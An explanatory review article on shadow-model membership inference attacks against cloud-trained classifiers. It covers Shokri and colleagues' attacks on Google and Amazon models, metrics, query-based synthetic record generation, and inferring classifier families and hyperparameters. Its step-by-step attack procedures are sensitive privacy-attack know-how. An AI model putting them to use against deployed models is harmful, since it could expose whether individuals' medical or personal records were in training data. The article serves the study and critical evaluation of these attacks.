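# Shadow-model attacks when the attacker and the victim use the same machine-learning service

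## What a shadow-model attack is and what a shared training service gives the attacker

In a shadow-model attack, an attacker tries to learn about the data used to train a machine-learning model by building imitations of the model and studying them. Suppose a cancer clinic wants software that predicts how its patients will fare. It has no machine-learning staff, so it uploads its records to a public cloud service, gets a trained model back, and puts that model online, where anyone can log in, enter health details and receive a prediction. An employer considering a job candidate named Alice enters her details to find out whether the clinic's upload included her record, because if it did, she has been a cancer patient.

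*Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) uses a case like this to introduce membership inference, which means deciding whether a particular record was used to train a particular model. The employer already has Alice's details, or enough of them to fill in the form. The clinic's model is the victim model, which most papers call the target.

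Researchers disagree about how much this threatens anyone in practice. In *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026) note that the US standards body NIST and the UK's data-protection regulator, the ICO, both regard these attacks as a possible breach of confidentiality, but they argue that the threat is weak under realistic conditions. One reason they give is that training data rarely cover a whole population. The person in the clinic's files might be someone else who matches everything the employer knows about Alice, so she can plausibly deny that it was her.

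The cloud company in the example runs a training service, which takes a customer's data and returns a trained model, usually behind a query interface. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) introduced shadow models as a way to attack the models such services produce. Google shut down one of the products they attacked, its Prediction API, in April 2018, but this kind of service still exists. Google Cloud's *Get online inferences and explanations* gives instructions for deploying a classifier for tabular data to an endpoint, an address that accepts queries. Google Cloud documents the reply as a list of the possible classes with a confidence score for each.

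That list of scores is called a confidence vector. If the clinic's model distinguishes three outcomes, the vector for one patient might be 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01. An outsider has black-box access if they can submit records and read the model's answers but cannot see its internals.

### Why training records stand out

Most of the signal comes from overfitting, which occurs when a model performs better on its training records than on new records from the same population. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, measure overfitting as the average loss on new records minus the average loss on training records, where loss measures how wrong a prediction is. They prove that this gap is enough to give an attacker some advantage.

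Suppose the clinic's model correctly classifies 95% of its training records and 75% of new ones. If the attacker labels a record "in" whenever the model classifies it correctly, he catches 95% of the members and wrongly flags 75% of the non-members. Yeom and colleagues call this 20-percentage-point difference the membership advantage. For a classifier scored simply as right or wrong, it equals the gap between training accuracy and accuracy on new records. Any overfitted classifier therefore leaks a little information about membership, even to an attacker who has never trained a shadow model.

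The attack is crude because it wrongly labels three quarters of the records outside the training set as members. The confidence vector gives more detailed information. Training lowers the loss on the training records, so an overfitted model tends to return higher confidence in the correct class for those records than for others. Shokri and colleagues also found differences in how the probability spreads over the remaining classes.

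Models can also leak information about their training data for reasons other than overfitting. Yeom and colleagues construct a dishonest training algorithm that adds artificial records to the data, computed from the real ones with a secret key. To test whether Alice's record was in the training data, anyone with the key can compute the corresponding artificial record, submit it, and check whether the model returns the planted label. The model behaves almost normally on ordinary inputs, so a customer of a closed service would have little chance of noticing the change from its predictions. Shokri and colleagues found that even honestly trained models of different types leak different amounts when they overfit to the same degree.

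Much of the published evidence comes from badly overfitted victim models. In the critical review, Jebreel and colleagues could compute the gap between training and test accuracy for 37 pairings of an attack with a dataset, and the gap exceeded ten percentage points in 27 of them. A careful developer would try to avoid such overfitting, but the clinic may not be able to, because the provider may offer little or no control over the settings that limit it. Shokri and colleagues made this complaint about the services of their day.

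### The attack step by step

The employer sees that the model returns 0.97 for Alice, but he cannot tell from this number alone whether her record was in the training data. The model may return 0.97 for every patient like her. To interpret the number, he needs examples of the model's output on members and non-members of the training set, and the clinic will not tell him which patients are which. Shadow models provide substitute examples, because he trains them himself and knows which records he used.

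1. The attacker obtains labelled records that resemble the victim's training data. He may have his own sample from the same population, or a noisy copy of similar data. Failing that, he can generate records from published statistics, or start from random ones and keep altering them until the victim classifies them with high confidence.
2. He splits these records and trains several shadow models, each on a known part of the data, and holds back other records that the model never sees.
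3. He queries each shadow model with its own training records and with an equal number of held-back ones. He labels the first set of outputs "in" and the second "out".
4. He trains an attack model on the labelled outputs. It takes a record's true class and its confidence vector, and returns "in" or "out". Shokri and colleagues train a separate attack model for each class, since the vectors look different from class to class.
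5. He queries the victim with Alice's record and gives the resulting vector to the attack model.

None of this requires access to the victim model's internals. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026), which tests AI agents on clinical models, uses the attack because an agent can therefore carry it out from a command line.

Step 2, training the shadow models, takes the most computation. Shokri and colleagues trained between 10 and 100 of them, depending on the dataset. *Toward Efficient Inference Attacks* (2025) says the computation needed to train so many limits how practical the whole family of attacks is, especially against large models.

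### The assumption that carries the attack

The attack model is trained only on the outputs of shadow models, but in step 5 the attacker applies it to the victim model, which he did not train. Its verdict on Alice is meaningful only if the differences that separate "in" from "out" on the shadow models also separate them on the victim model. Shokri and colleagues observe, with support from their experiments, that similar models trained on similar data by the same service behave alike. They do not prove this, and the usual procedure does not check whether it holds for the model under attack. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) points out that standard shadow training does not use knowledge of the particular victim, so any resemblance between the shadow models and the victim model has to come from the data and the training.

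The assumption can fail if the employer's data differ from the clinic's. His stand-in records may describe healthier people, or come from a generator that matches how often each symptom occurs but not how symptoms are related. His shadow models then learn, and overfit to, patterns that the clinic's patients do not show.

A different training pipeline can make the attack fail even when the attacker's data are perfect. The pipeline is everything that turns data into a model, including the preprocessing, the algorithm, the rule for when to stop, and the hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. For example, an attacker who trains his shadow models for too long might get confidences of about 0.99 on their own training records and 0.90 on other records. The attack model then learns a threshold between those two values. If the clinic's model was trained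 for less time and returns 0.88 on members and 0.80 on non-members, the attack model will label everyone "out". If the two sets of numbers were swapped, it would label everyone "in".

Any such difference in how the shadows and the victim were trained is a mismatch. LiRA is a strong attack that compares the victim's score on a record with scores from shadow models trained with and without that record. Jebreel, Khalil and colleagues (2026) observe in *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* that the standard tests of LiRA give the attacker near-perfect data and a copy of the victim's architecture and pipeline. They cite evidence that even mild mismatches can shift the scores and increase false alarms.

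Differences in data or pipeline weaken the attack by producing a different decision rule, which is the way a classifier maps inputs to labels and confidences. A decision tree sorts records by a series of tests on their features, and one patient with an unusual combination of symptoms can add a new branch. A naive Bayes classifier weighs each symptom separately, so one patient among thousands barely changes it. Truex and colleagues use this difference to explain why decision trees leaked so much more than naive Bayes in their experiments. An attack model that has learned to detect the effect of a new branch will have little to detect in a naive Bayes victim.

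The decision rule is worth distinguishing from its causes because two different pipelines may yield nearly the same rule, in which case the mismatch does not weaken the attack. A single pipeline may also yield quite different rules on different data, particularly if it selects its algorithm based on the data.

### What the service supplies

An outsider would ordinarily have to find out or guess how the clinic trained its model. Shokri and colleagues allow for an attacker who knows the model's type, architecture and training algorithm, and for one who knows none of these but can use the service that trained it. The second attacker doesn't need that knowledge because step 2 only requires him to run the training pipeline. He opens an account and uploads his own records in the format that the clinic's model accepts, and the service trains models on them with the same automated process that it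 used for the clinic. He can use these models as shadows even though he understands no better than the clinic does how the service made them.

Yeom and colleagues describe a similar method more generally. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's error rates can draw fresh samples, retrain the algorithm on them, and measure how the errors on training records differ from the errors on new ones. They assume that the attacker knows which algorithm to run, but an attacker using a public service can run the algorithm without knowing which one it is.

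This is a same-service attack, and Shokri and colleagues tried it with some success on models from Google and Amazon. The attacker still has to find suitable data and pay for every shadow model. If the service offers options, he does not know which ones the clinic chose. If the provider has changed its methods since the clinic's upload, his shadow models come from a newer pipeline than the clinic's model. And if the service selects an algorithm to suit each customer's data, it may select a different one for his. But he is better off than an attacker whose victim trained its model in-house with software nobody else can run, because that attacker has to guess at the entire pipeline.

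### Measuring success

Researchers score these attacks on records whose membership they already know. The table gives invented counts for one attack on 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, using a loose standard and then a strict one for calling a record a member.

| Standard | Members declared "in" | Members declared "out" | Non-members declared "in" | Non-members declared "out" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
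| Loose | 800 | 200 | 300 | 700 |
| Strict | 20 | 980 | 1 | 999 |

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct, which in the loose row is 1,500 of 2,000, or 75%. Precision is the share of records declared "in" that are members, here 800 of 1,100, or 73%. Recall, also called the true-positive rate, is the share of members that the attack finds, here 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of non-members that the attack wrongly flags, here 30%.

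In the strict row, accuracy falls to 51%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Yet 20 of the 21 records declared "in" are members, a precision of 95%. If Alice is one of the 21, the employer has good reason to believe she is a member, at least when half of the candidates are members. Precision drops when members are rarer. Researchers usually report such a result as the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate, in this case 2% at 0.1%.

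Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that this last measure is the one that matters. They compare an attack that identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on the rest with another that is right 50.05% of the time on everybody. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first endangers anyone. They also tested a real attack, which classifies low-loss records as members, on an image classifier, and it reached 60% accuracy on a balanced set. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its predictions of membership should have been most reliable, it was right 48% of the time, and at a false-positive rate of 0.1% it identified no members. High average accuracy is therefore little evidence that an attacker could trust the result for one patient.

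The two rows of the table differ in their membership threshold. The attack computes a score for each record and declares the record a member if the score exceeds the threshold. The attacker chooses this threshold and can change it without querying the victim again. The victim's decision rule also turns numbers into decisions, but the attacker cannot change the rule the clinic's model uses to classify Alice's outlook, because training fixed it.

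The attacker still has to set a threshold, and because he has no records from the clinic with known membership, he has to choose it using his shadow models. A mismatch between the shadows and the victim can then hurt him in two ways. It may shift all the victim's scores by a similar amount, as with the overtrained shadows above. Members still rank above non-members in that case, and the attack fails only because the threshold is in the wrong place. Or the mismatch may change the ranking so that members no longer score above non-members, and then no threshold will make the attack work.

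## The 2017 attacks on models trained by Google and Amazon

Shokri and colleagues carried out the first same-service attacks and presented them in 2017 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their results are now dated, because Google has closed the product that leaked the most and researchers now score attacks more strictly. But much of the later work on shadow models builds on their paper.

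### Two services that hid their methods

Google Prediction API had no settings. Amazon ML didn't let customers choose the type of model either, but it did offer a few settings. Shokri and colleagues varied the maximum number of passes over the training data (10 by default) and the strength of L2 regularization (0.000001 by default), a penalty on large weights that limits overfitting. They attacked one Amazon model trained with these defaults and another trained with a maximum of 100 passes and a penalty of 0.0001.

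Neither company told its customers which learning algorithm it used, according to Shokri and colleagues. Documentation from AWS, Amazon's cloud division, now lists logistic regression for two-class problems and multinomial logistic regression for problems with more classes. The second method gives every feature a weight for each class, adds up the weights that apply to a record, and converts the totals into probabilities. The page is undated, so it is unclear whether an attacker in 2017 could have looked this up.

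### What "behaving alike" has to mean

The attack rests on the premise that one service turns similar data into models that behave alike. The shadow models and the victim only have to show the same kind of difference between their outputs on their own training records and their outputs on other records. They don't have to make the same predictions for any particular shopper or patient. They are trained on different people's records, and their internal parameters are independent.

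The premise has two conditions, similar data and a shared service. Shokri and colleagues varied the data while keeping the service fixed, but never did the reverse. The shared-service condition could fail if a service chose the type of model to suit each customer's data. Another group studied how services of the period made that choice, also in 2017.

### The purchase experiment

The main experiment used shopping histories from a public data-science competition. Each record had 600 yes-or-no entries, each showing whether the shopper had bought a particular product. Shokri and colleagues used clustering to group the shoppers into 100 purchase styles, and the victim model predicted a shopper's style from these entries.

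The researchers drew 10,000 records at random and had Google and Amazon train victim models on them. For each attack they used 20 shadow models, trained on other records from the same collection. The shadow models' training sets could overlap with one another but never with the victim's. The researchers then trained one attack model per class, usually a small neural network with one hidden layer. The attack also worked when they had Google's service train the attack model, although they then had no control over its structure either.

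The attack's test set had equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing would give a precision of 0.5. The table shows the attack's median precision over the 100 classes and the victim's accuracy at predicting purchase styles.

| Victim model | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Median attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 99.9% | 65.6% | 0.94 |
| Amazon, default settings | 94.1% | 46.8% | 0.74 |
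| Amazon, 100 passes and stronger penalty | 100% | 50.4% | 0.84 |

Recall was close to 1 against all three models, so the attack missed hardly any members, and nearly all its mistakes were non-members flagged as members. In a class with equal numbers of members and non-members, a precision of 0.94 at full recall means the attack wrongly flags about 6% of the non-members, while a precision of 0.74 means it wrongly flags about 35%.

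The 94% and 74% figures are precision figures, but the paper's introduction calls them "median accuracy", and people who cite the introduction may repeat the mistake. This understates the attack's accuracy, because with recall near 1, a precision of 0.94 corresponds to an accuracy of about 97%, and 0.74 to about 82%.

The even split between members and non-members inflates the attack's precision much more. If only one candidate in a hundred were a member, precision at the same false-alarm rates would fall to about 14% against the Google model and below 3% against the default Amazon model. An employer screening job applicants would probably face a similarly low share of members, since most applicants were never patients at the clinic.

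Shokri and colleagues did not report the attack's true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The attack may have been able to identify some members with near certainty, because its precision was 1 or very close to it in the most exposed tenth of the Google model's classes. But Carlini and colleagues found that most attacks from before 2021 have poor true-positive rates at low false-positive rates, so a high median precision is weak evidence that an attack can identify members this reliably.

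### Where the attack failed

Among the models trained on Google's service, the attack worked best on the one for the purchase task with 100 classes. Shokri and colleagues also attacked Google models trained on four easier versions of the task, with fewer classes, and on three other datasets. The Adult dataset contains census records, and the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. MNIST contains images of handwritten digits. The location dataset contains check-ins around Bangkok on the social network Foursquare, with users sorted into 30 types.

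The last column of the next table, which is not from the paper, gives the precision of the crude attack that Yeom and colleagues analysed. This attack labels a record "in" whenever the victim classifies it correctly, so its precision can be calculated from the victim's two accuracy figures.

| Google model | Classes | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Shadow attack precision | Crude attack precision |
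|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 2 | 84.8% | 84.2% | 0.503 | 0.502 |
| MNIST | 10 | 98.4% | 92.8% | 0.517 | 0.515 |
| Location | 30 | 100% | 67.3% | 0.678 | 0.598 |
| Purchases | 2 | 99.9% | 98.4% | 0.505 | 0.504 |
| Purchases | 10 | 99.9% | 86.6% | 0.550 | 0.536 |
| Purchases | 20 | 100% | 78.1% | 0.590 | 0.561 |
| Purchases | 50 | 100% | 69.3% | 0.860 | 0.591 |
| Purchases | 100 | 99.9% | 65.9% | 0.935 | 0.603 |

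On Adult, MNIST and the two-class purchase data, the attack was barely better than random guessing. In five of the eight rows, the shadow models improved on the crude attack by less than three percentage points. They made a large difference only for purchases with 50 or 100 classes, and a moderate one for the location data. A same-service attacker who trained 20 or 50 shadow models would often have learned almost nothing more than by checking whether the victim's prediction was right.

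Shokri and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure on Adult. The model was hardly overfitted, and with two classes the confidence scores always add up to 1, so the attacker has only one number to use. For MNIST, they point to the small number of classes and the similarity of the images within each class. More generally, they argue that a model with more classes has to store more information about its training data to tell them apart. The purchase results fit this, but overfitting increased along with the number of classes. As the classes went from 2 to 100, accuracy on new records fell by more than 30 points while accuracy on training records stayed near 100%, so we can't separate the two effects.

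Kwon, Woo and Koo (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Black-Box Based Membership Inference Attacks*, found attacks similarly ineffective against their own two-class model, which sorted images of identity cards and driving licences into real and fake. They measured attacks by AUC, roughly the chance that a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An attack of the kind Shokri and colleagues invented scored 0.64 on a standard set of small photographs with ten classes. On the identity documents, it scored 0.50 when they divided the images at random and 0.54 when they kept all of each person's images on the same side of the split, though in the second case it might have been picking up differences between the people.

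The 0.503 for Adult means that the typical person in the data was safe from this attack, but some individuals could still have been exposed. Long, Bindschaedler and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Membership Inferences on Well-Generalized Learning Models*, returned to Adult and MNIST with neural networks that were not overfitted. They looked for unusual records, those with few near neighbours in the data, then trained reference models without a given record and checked whether the victim's loss on that record was suspiciously low by comparison. They selected 16 of 20,000 MNIST images and could infer their presence in about 74% of the models, with 93% precision. For 13 people in Adult, they could do this in only about 5% of the models, with 74% precision.

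### Three ways to make shadow data

In the purchase experiments above, the attacker is assumed to have thousands of real records from the same population as the victim's. Shokri and colleagues also tried the attack with worse data, still using Google's service to train both the shadow models and the victim model.

The mildest case is noisy real data, made by replacing a random 10% or 20% of the entries in genuine location records with random values. Precision fell from 0.678 with clean data to 0.666 with 10% noise and 0.613 with 20%, while recall stayed at 0.98 or above.

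In the second case, the attacker has only published statistics, which for the purchase data meant how often shoppers bought each product. Shokri and colleagues generated 187,300 synthetic shoppers by drawing each of the 600 entries in a shopper's record independently at its overall rate. The synthetic data has the right number of buyers for each product, but products that real shoppers tend to buy together appear together only by chance.

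An attacker with no data and no statistics can use the victim model itself as a guide. The reasoning is that a record which the victim confidently assigns to a class probably resembles the training records of that class. The search for such records is a form of hill climbing, which means making random changes and keeping those that help:

1. The attacker picks a class and fills in a record with random values.
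2. He submits the record to the victim and notes its confidence in the chosen class.
3. He changes some randomly chosen entries, 128 of the 600 at first, and submits the record again. If the confidence is at least as high as before, he keeps the new version, and otherwise he goes back to the old one. After ten rejections in a row he halves the number of entries he changes, though he never goes below four.
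4. Once the chosen class is the victim's top prediction and the confidence exceeds 0.2, he accepts the record with a probability equal to that confidence. If the draw goes against him, he carries on searching.

Each synthetic record took about 156 queries on average. Shokri and colleagues made 30,000 of them, which took about 4.7 million queries before the attack itself began. With either of the other methods, the attacker queries the victim's model only once for each person he wants to check. The services charged developers for queries, so the victim might well have noticed the extra queries on its bill.

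The victim model's confidence in the finished records was also fairly low. It averaged 0.24, which is high only compared with the 0.01 average across all 100 classes.

With real shadow data, the attack on the Google purchase model had an overall precision of 0.935 and a recall of 0.994. Shadow records generated from statistics gave a precision of 0.795 and a recall of 0.991. Those from the hill-climbing search gave a higher precision, 0.896, but recall dropped to 0.526, so the attack missed nearly half the members.

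Which kind of synthetic data is better therefore depends on what the attacker wants. The search is better if he needs to trust a verdict of "in", but it has the lowest overall accuracy. On a balanced test, these figures imply an accuracy of roughly 96% for real data, 87% for the statistics and 73% for the search. The paper's introduction gives the accuracy with fully synthetic data as 90%, which is again the precision, and this time the error makes the attack look much stronger than it was. Comparing the three kinds of data isn't quite fair to the search, though, because Shokri and colleagues trained only 8 shadow models on its records and 20 on each of the other two kinds, and they say that more shadow models make a better attack.

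The search also failed for a few classes, with a precision below 0.1. Each of these classes made up less than 0.6% of the victim's training data, and some had fewer than 30 records out of 10,000. At the cancer clinic, they might be the patients with the rarest outcomes. The victim model had too few examples of these classes to predict them with high confidence, so its confidence scores gave the search little guidance.

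These experiments support one half of the premise. At least for records like these, the attack on a badly overfitted model will still work for most classes even if the shadow data is quite wrong.

### Why the Google model leaked more than Amazon's

Overfitting alone does not explain why Google's model leaked more than Amazon's. The gap between accuracy on training records and accuracy on new ones was 34 percentage points for the Google model, 47 for the default Amazon model and 50 for the other. Shokri and colleagues describe Google's model as less overfitted than one of Amazon's, but by this measure it was less overfitted than both. The crude attack would have had a precision of about 0.60 against Google and 0.67 against either Amazon model. The shadow attack was more precise against Google's model than against Amazon's, so most of the information that exposed Google's training records must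 have been in the confidence scores.

Shokri and colleagues based their finding about model types on this comparison, and the finding is plausible given what is now known about Amazon ML. In multinomial logistic regression, one shopper's record can influence the model only by shifting weights that also apply to everyone else who bought the same products. A more flexible model, such as a decision tree, can adapt to one shopper's particular combination of purchases.

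A rough check comes from Truex and colleagues, who built a similar 100-class purchase dataset and attacked several types of model trained on their own machines. Precision was 92% against decision trees, 84% against logistic regression and 55% against naive Bayes. The logistic regression figure matches the one for Amazon's longer-trained model, though this may be a coincidence because the data and settings differed. The spread between model types is easily wide enough to account for the difference between Google and Amazon.

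Truex and colleagues reprint the Google results in a column labeled as neural networks, but Shokri and colleagues say they did not know which algorithm the service used.

Training settings also mattered. The attack's median precision differed by ten percentage points between the two Amazon models, which were presumably of the same type. The model against which the attack was more precise had been trained with ten times as many passes over the data and a regularization penalty a hundred times stronger. The extra passes are the likelier cause, since a stronger penalty should reduce overfitting, but the experiment can't confirm this because both settings changed at once.

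These numbers are also hard to read as a ranking of the services, because an attack's precision depends both on how much the victim leaks and on how closely the shadow models match it. The attack on Google's model might have been more precise partly because its shadow models were closer matches. Shokri and colleagues treat the difference as one of leakage, and advise services that choose models automatically to consider this risk along with accuracy and to warn their customers about it. That advice seems reasonable under either explanation.

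### The missing control

In the paper by Shokri and colleagues, every attack on a Google or Amazon model used shadow models trained on the same service as the victim. The results confirm that such attacks can work, but they can't show how much the shared service contributed, because the paper has no attack with shadow models from a different service for comparison. The researchers nevertheless say that their results confirm the value of training shadow models on the victim's own service.

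The researchers could easily have made the comparison, because the Google and Amazon victims had the same training records and shadow models already existed for attacking each. They could have run the attack model built for Amazon against the Google victim, and vice versa, without training anything new. If precision against Google had fallen from 0.94 to near the crude attack's 0.60, the attack's success would have depended mostly on the shared service. If it had stayed at 0.90, almost any overfitted shadow model might have been enough, and an attacker would have had little need for an account with the victim's provider. The result would also matter to a company that trains its models in-house and relies on outsiders being unable to copy its methods.

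No later study appears to have filled the gap. Long and colleagues kept the assumption that the attacker either knows the training algorithm or can run it as a black box. *ML-Leaks* (2018) repeated the attack on Google's service using different datasets for the shadow and victim models, but trained both on that service. Kwon and colleagues cited commercial services as their motivation but trained both the victim and the shadow models on their own server and assumed the attacker knew the victim's architecture.

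The closest substitutes come from researchers who varied the type of model on their own machines, and their findings conflict. Truex and colleagues argue that the shadow models need not be the same type as the victim. *Membership-Doctor* (2022) also reports that the attacker doesn't need a matching architecture. But in *Data and Model Dependencies of Membership Inference Attacks* (2020), Tonni, Vatsalan and colleagues tried combinations of five types of classifier and found that the attack's accuracy depended heavily on which shadow they paired with which victim. Using several types of shadow model together improved their attacks.

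Settling the question about model types would not fully settle the question about services, because two services may both use logistic regression and still prepare the data differently or stop training at different points. Measuring the effect of sharing a service would require shadow models from at least two live services, tested against the same victims. Nobody can now do this with the original pair of services, because the Prediction API is gone.

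## How hidden services choose a classifier: a 2017 measurement study

A shared service helps the attacker only if it handles his data the way it handled the victim's. In *Complexity vs. Performance*, presented at the Internet Measurement Conference, Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2017) found signs that two black-box services used different kinds of classifier for different customers' data. They wanted to know how much accuracy network researchers give up by leaving their machine learning to a cloud company, and were not studying privacy.

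Between October 2016 and February 2017, researchers trained models on six machine-learning services, using 119 datasets with two classes each. The services included Google Prediction API, Amazon ML, Microsoft's service, and a start-up's service called ABM (Automatic Business Modeler). Microsoft let customers control nearly every step, while Google and ABM offered no settings.

Providers have good reason to choose a classifier to suit each dataset. On services that let users choose, picking the best classifier for each dataset raised the average F-score, which combines precision and recall, by 14.6% over the default. Selecting features raised it by 6.1%, and tuning the classifier's parameters by 3.4%. Google and ABM, which gave users nothing to adjust, scored higher than the default models of Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO, so Yao and colleagues suspected that the two services were choosing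 classifiers without showing users. This is weak evidence on its own, because Amazon's default models scored higher still, and Amazon's documentation describes a single algorithm for classification.

### Drawing the boundary with 10,000 queries

A two-class classifier divides all possible records into two regions, and the border between them is its decision boundary. If each record has only two features, records can be plotted as points on a page and the boundary as a line. The line is always straight for a linear classifier, such as logistic regression, but it can bend for a non-linear one, such as a decision tree.

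Yao and colleagues used two artificial datasets with two features each. In CIRCLE, one class surrounds the other, so no straight line can separate them. In LINEAR, a straight line separates the classes about as well as any boundary can. The data are noisy, so a non-linear classifier tends to overfit and often does worse. They had Google and ABM train a model on each dataset, then queried every model at the points of a 100 by 100 grid and plotted the predicted classes.

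On LINEAR, both services produced a straight boundary. On CIRCLE, Google's boundary was a circle and ABM's was a rectangle. Yao and colleagues concluded that ABM had probably used a decision tree, which cuts on one feature at a time and so produces a boundary made of horizontal and vertical pieces. Google's smooth curve looked more like the result of a kernel method, which classifies a record by its similarity to training records. Each service had therefore changed its kind of decision rule to suit the data, and the two used different kinds for CIRCLE.

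The plots don't show whether a service switches between separate algorithms or runs a single, flexible one, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker who rents the service doesn't need to know which it is. The plots are also practical only for records with very few features. With three features, the same grid would take a million queries, and each shopper's record in the purchase experiment had 600 entries.

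### Recognizing the classifier family from its predictions

For larger records, Yao and colleagues used a method like a shadow-model attack, but it infers the type of algorithm instead of membership. For each of the 119 datasets, they trained many models with known algorithms, some on their own machines and others on the three services that let customers choose the algorithm. They then trained a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, to classify models as linear or non-linear. The forest's inputs were each model's predicted labels on test records and summary scores such as accuracy and precision.

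On many datasets the recognizer didn't work well, because linear and non-linear models made similar predictions. The researchers kept the 64 datasets on which it achieved an F-score above 0.95 in validation. All 64 recognizers scored above 0.96 on models held back for a final test, and the researchers then applied them to Google and ABM.

They classed Google's model as linear on 39 of the 64 datasets and ABM's on 44. The two services' classifications matched on 49 datasets and differed on 15. Those totals imply the following breakdown.

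| | ABM linear | ABM non-linear |
|---|---|---|
| Google linear | 34 | 5 |
| Google non-linear | 10 | 15 |

If the two services had picked families at random at these rates, they would have agreed on about 35 datasets. They agreed on 49, which suggests that both based their choices on something in the data, though with different tests or standards.

None of the providers would confirm the findings, because they treated their methods as proprietary. The researchers had also trained the recognizers on other companies' models, so the recognizers could have misclassified an unfamiliar algorithm at Google or ABM. The researchers kept only datasets on which the two families behave differently, so 39 out of 64 does not estimate how often Google chose a linear model in general.

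Yao and colleagues cite Amazon's documentation as saying that its service used logistic regression, so an attacker could have looked this up by the time their paper appeared in November 2017. Yet on 10 of the 64 datasets, the recognizers classed Amazon's model as non-linear under more than half of the settings tried, and its decision boundary on the CIRCLE dataset was curved. The researchers suspect that Amazon added a non-linear technique to logistic regression or also used other classifiers.

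The documentation could still be accurate. Logistic regression produces a nonlinear boundary if the service first divides each numerical feature into ranges and gives each range its own weight. If Amazon did only that, its model in the purchase experiment would still have been linear, since yes-or-no entries have no ranges to divide. Whether or not the documentation was accurate, an attacker who read "logistic regression" in it and trained a plain version locally could have got a different decision rule from the victim's.

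An attacker could not have worked out the hidden choice by asking which classifier suits the data best. Yao and colleagues tried a simple strategy of training one logistic regression and one decision tree with default settings and keeping the better of the two. It beat Google on 43 of the 64 datasets and ABM on 48. In slightly more than half of those cases, the service had used a different family of classifier from the one that did better. Some of the shortfall may have come from poor tuning, and the researchers found only three datasets for Google and four for ABM where changing the family was clearly the best remedy. Still, the services evidently made some choices that a sensible attacker would not have predicted.

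### Consequences for shadow models

Yao and colleagues ran no privacy attacks, so any consequence for shadow models is an inference from their results.

These results suggest that using the victim's service helps the attacker, because it reproduces the victim's hidden choices in his shadow models, including bad choices he would have been unlikely to guess. If the employer's data resemble the clinic's and both use Google, the employer's shadow models will tend to have the kind of curved boundary Google produces, whereas ABM would have produced a rectangular one.

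Both services changed classifier families from one dataset to another, so using the victim's service doesn't guarantee the attacker the same decision rule. The risk of a mismatch seems especially high with synthetic records. If the attacker generates each feature independently from published statistics, he removes the relationships between features that give a non-linear classifier its advantage, and a linear one may then do better in the service's internal comparison. When Shokri and colleagues generated shopper records this way, the precision of their attack on Google's purchase model dropped. A change of classifier might explain part of that drop, but the data were also less realistic, and nobody checked which classifier Google had trained. The measurements covered only two-class tasks, so it isn't known whether Google's service switched families on a task with 100 classes.

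Good data might not be enough either. Yao and colleagues trained one model per dataset on Google and ABM, so their results don't show whether a service would make the same choice for two samples from one population. If a linear and a non-linear model perform almost equally well on patients like the clinic's, a few hundred different records might change which one the service picks.

The recognition method requires knowing a model's training data, so the attacker can apply it to his shadow models but not to the clinic's model. With his shadow models, he can see whether the service keeps choosing the same family from one sample to the next. If it does, the clinic's model probably belongs to that family too.

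### What else queries can reveal

The family is only one of the hidden choices. Wang and Gong (2018), in *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning*, showed how to recover the strength of the regularization penalty. Many algorithms choose a model's weights by minimizing

loss + λ × penalty,

where λ is the hyperparameter that balances the two terms. At the minimum, the slope of this sum with respect to every weight is zero. If b is the list of slopes of the loss and a is the list of slopes of the penalty, then b + λa = 0. Each weight supplies one equation, and all of them share the single unknown λ. Real training stops slightly short of the exact minimum, so the equations don't agree perfectly, and Wang and Gong take the least-squares solution, λ = −(a·b)/(a·a).

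Suppose a model has two weights, and at their final values the penalty has slopes of 4 and 2 while the loss has slopes of −0.4 and −0.2. Increasing either weight would lower the loss but raise the penalty. For these effects to cancel, λ must be 0.1.

The attacker needs the training data, the algorithm and the model's weights to calculate b. If the service hides the weights, he can first recover them from its predictions by solving a different set of equations. On regression models with known weights, Wang and Gong estimated λ with a relative error below one part in ten thousand. They also tested a defence in which the provider rounds the weights before releasing them. Rounding to one decimal place greatly increased the error for some algorithms, but for LASSO, a form of regression with a different penalty, the error stayed around one part in a thousand or less.

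Wang and Gong tried the method on Amazon ML with a dataset of bank customers, using an outside tuning service to choose λ. Tuning and training on all the training data cost $1.02. They instead tuned and trained on 3% of it, sent 200 queries to recover the weights, calculated λ, and then trained on all the data with that value. This cost $0.16, and the resulting model was 0.92% less accurate in relative terms. The test doesn't show how precisely they recovered λ on Amazon, because a somewhat wrong value can yield nearly the same accuracy.

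The intended thief is a customer who wants to avoid paying for tuning. A membership attacker can't use the method on the clinic's model, because he would need the records whose membership he wants to infer. But he could use it on a shadow model he has bought, because he supplied its training data. If he also knows the rest of the pipeline, he could then train more shadow models on his own computer with the same penalty and stop paying the service.

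In *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, Oh and colleagues (2017) recovered many more settings without the victim's weights, but used much more computation. They trained 10,000 small networks to read handwritten digits, varying the architecture, the optimization method and the training data. This took about 40 days of graphics-processor time. They discarded the least accurate networks, added combinations of the rest, and used 5,000 to train a model, which they call a metamodel, that predicts 12 of a network's attributes from its outputs on a fixed set of 100 images.

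On 1,000 unfamiliar networks, the metamodel was right 73.4% of the time on average, compared with 34.9% for guessing. It was best at detecting architectural features, with accuracy of about 95% for dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. It identified the optimization algorithm 72% of the time and the batch size 50% of the time; guessing would give 33% for each. When Oh and colleagues designed the query images to draw out as much information as possible, average accuracy rose to 80.1%. These images look unnatural, so a provider might notice them.

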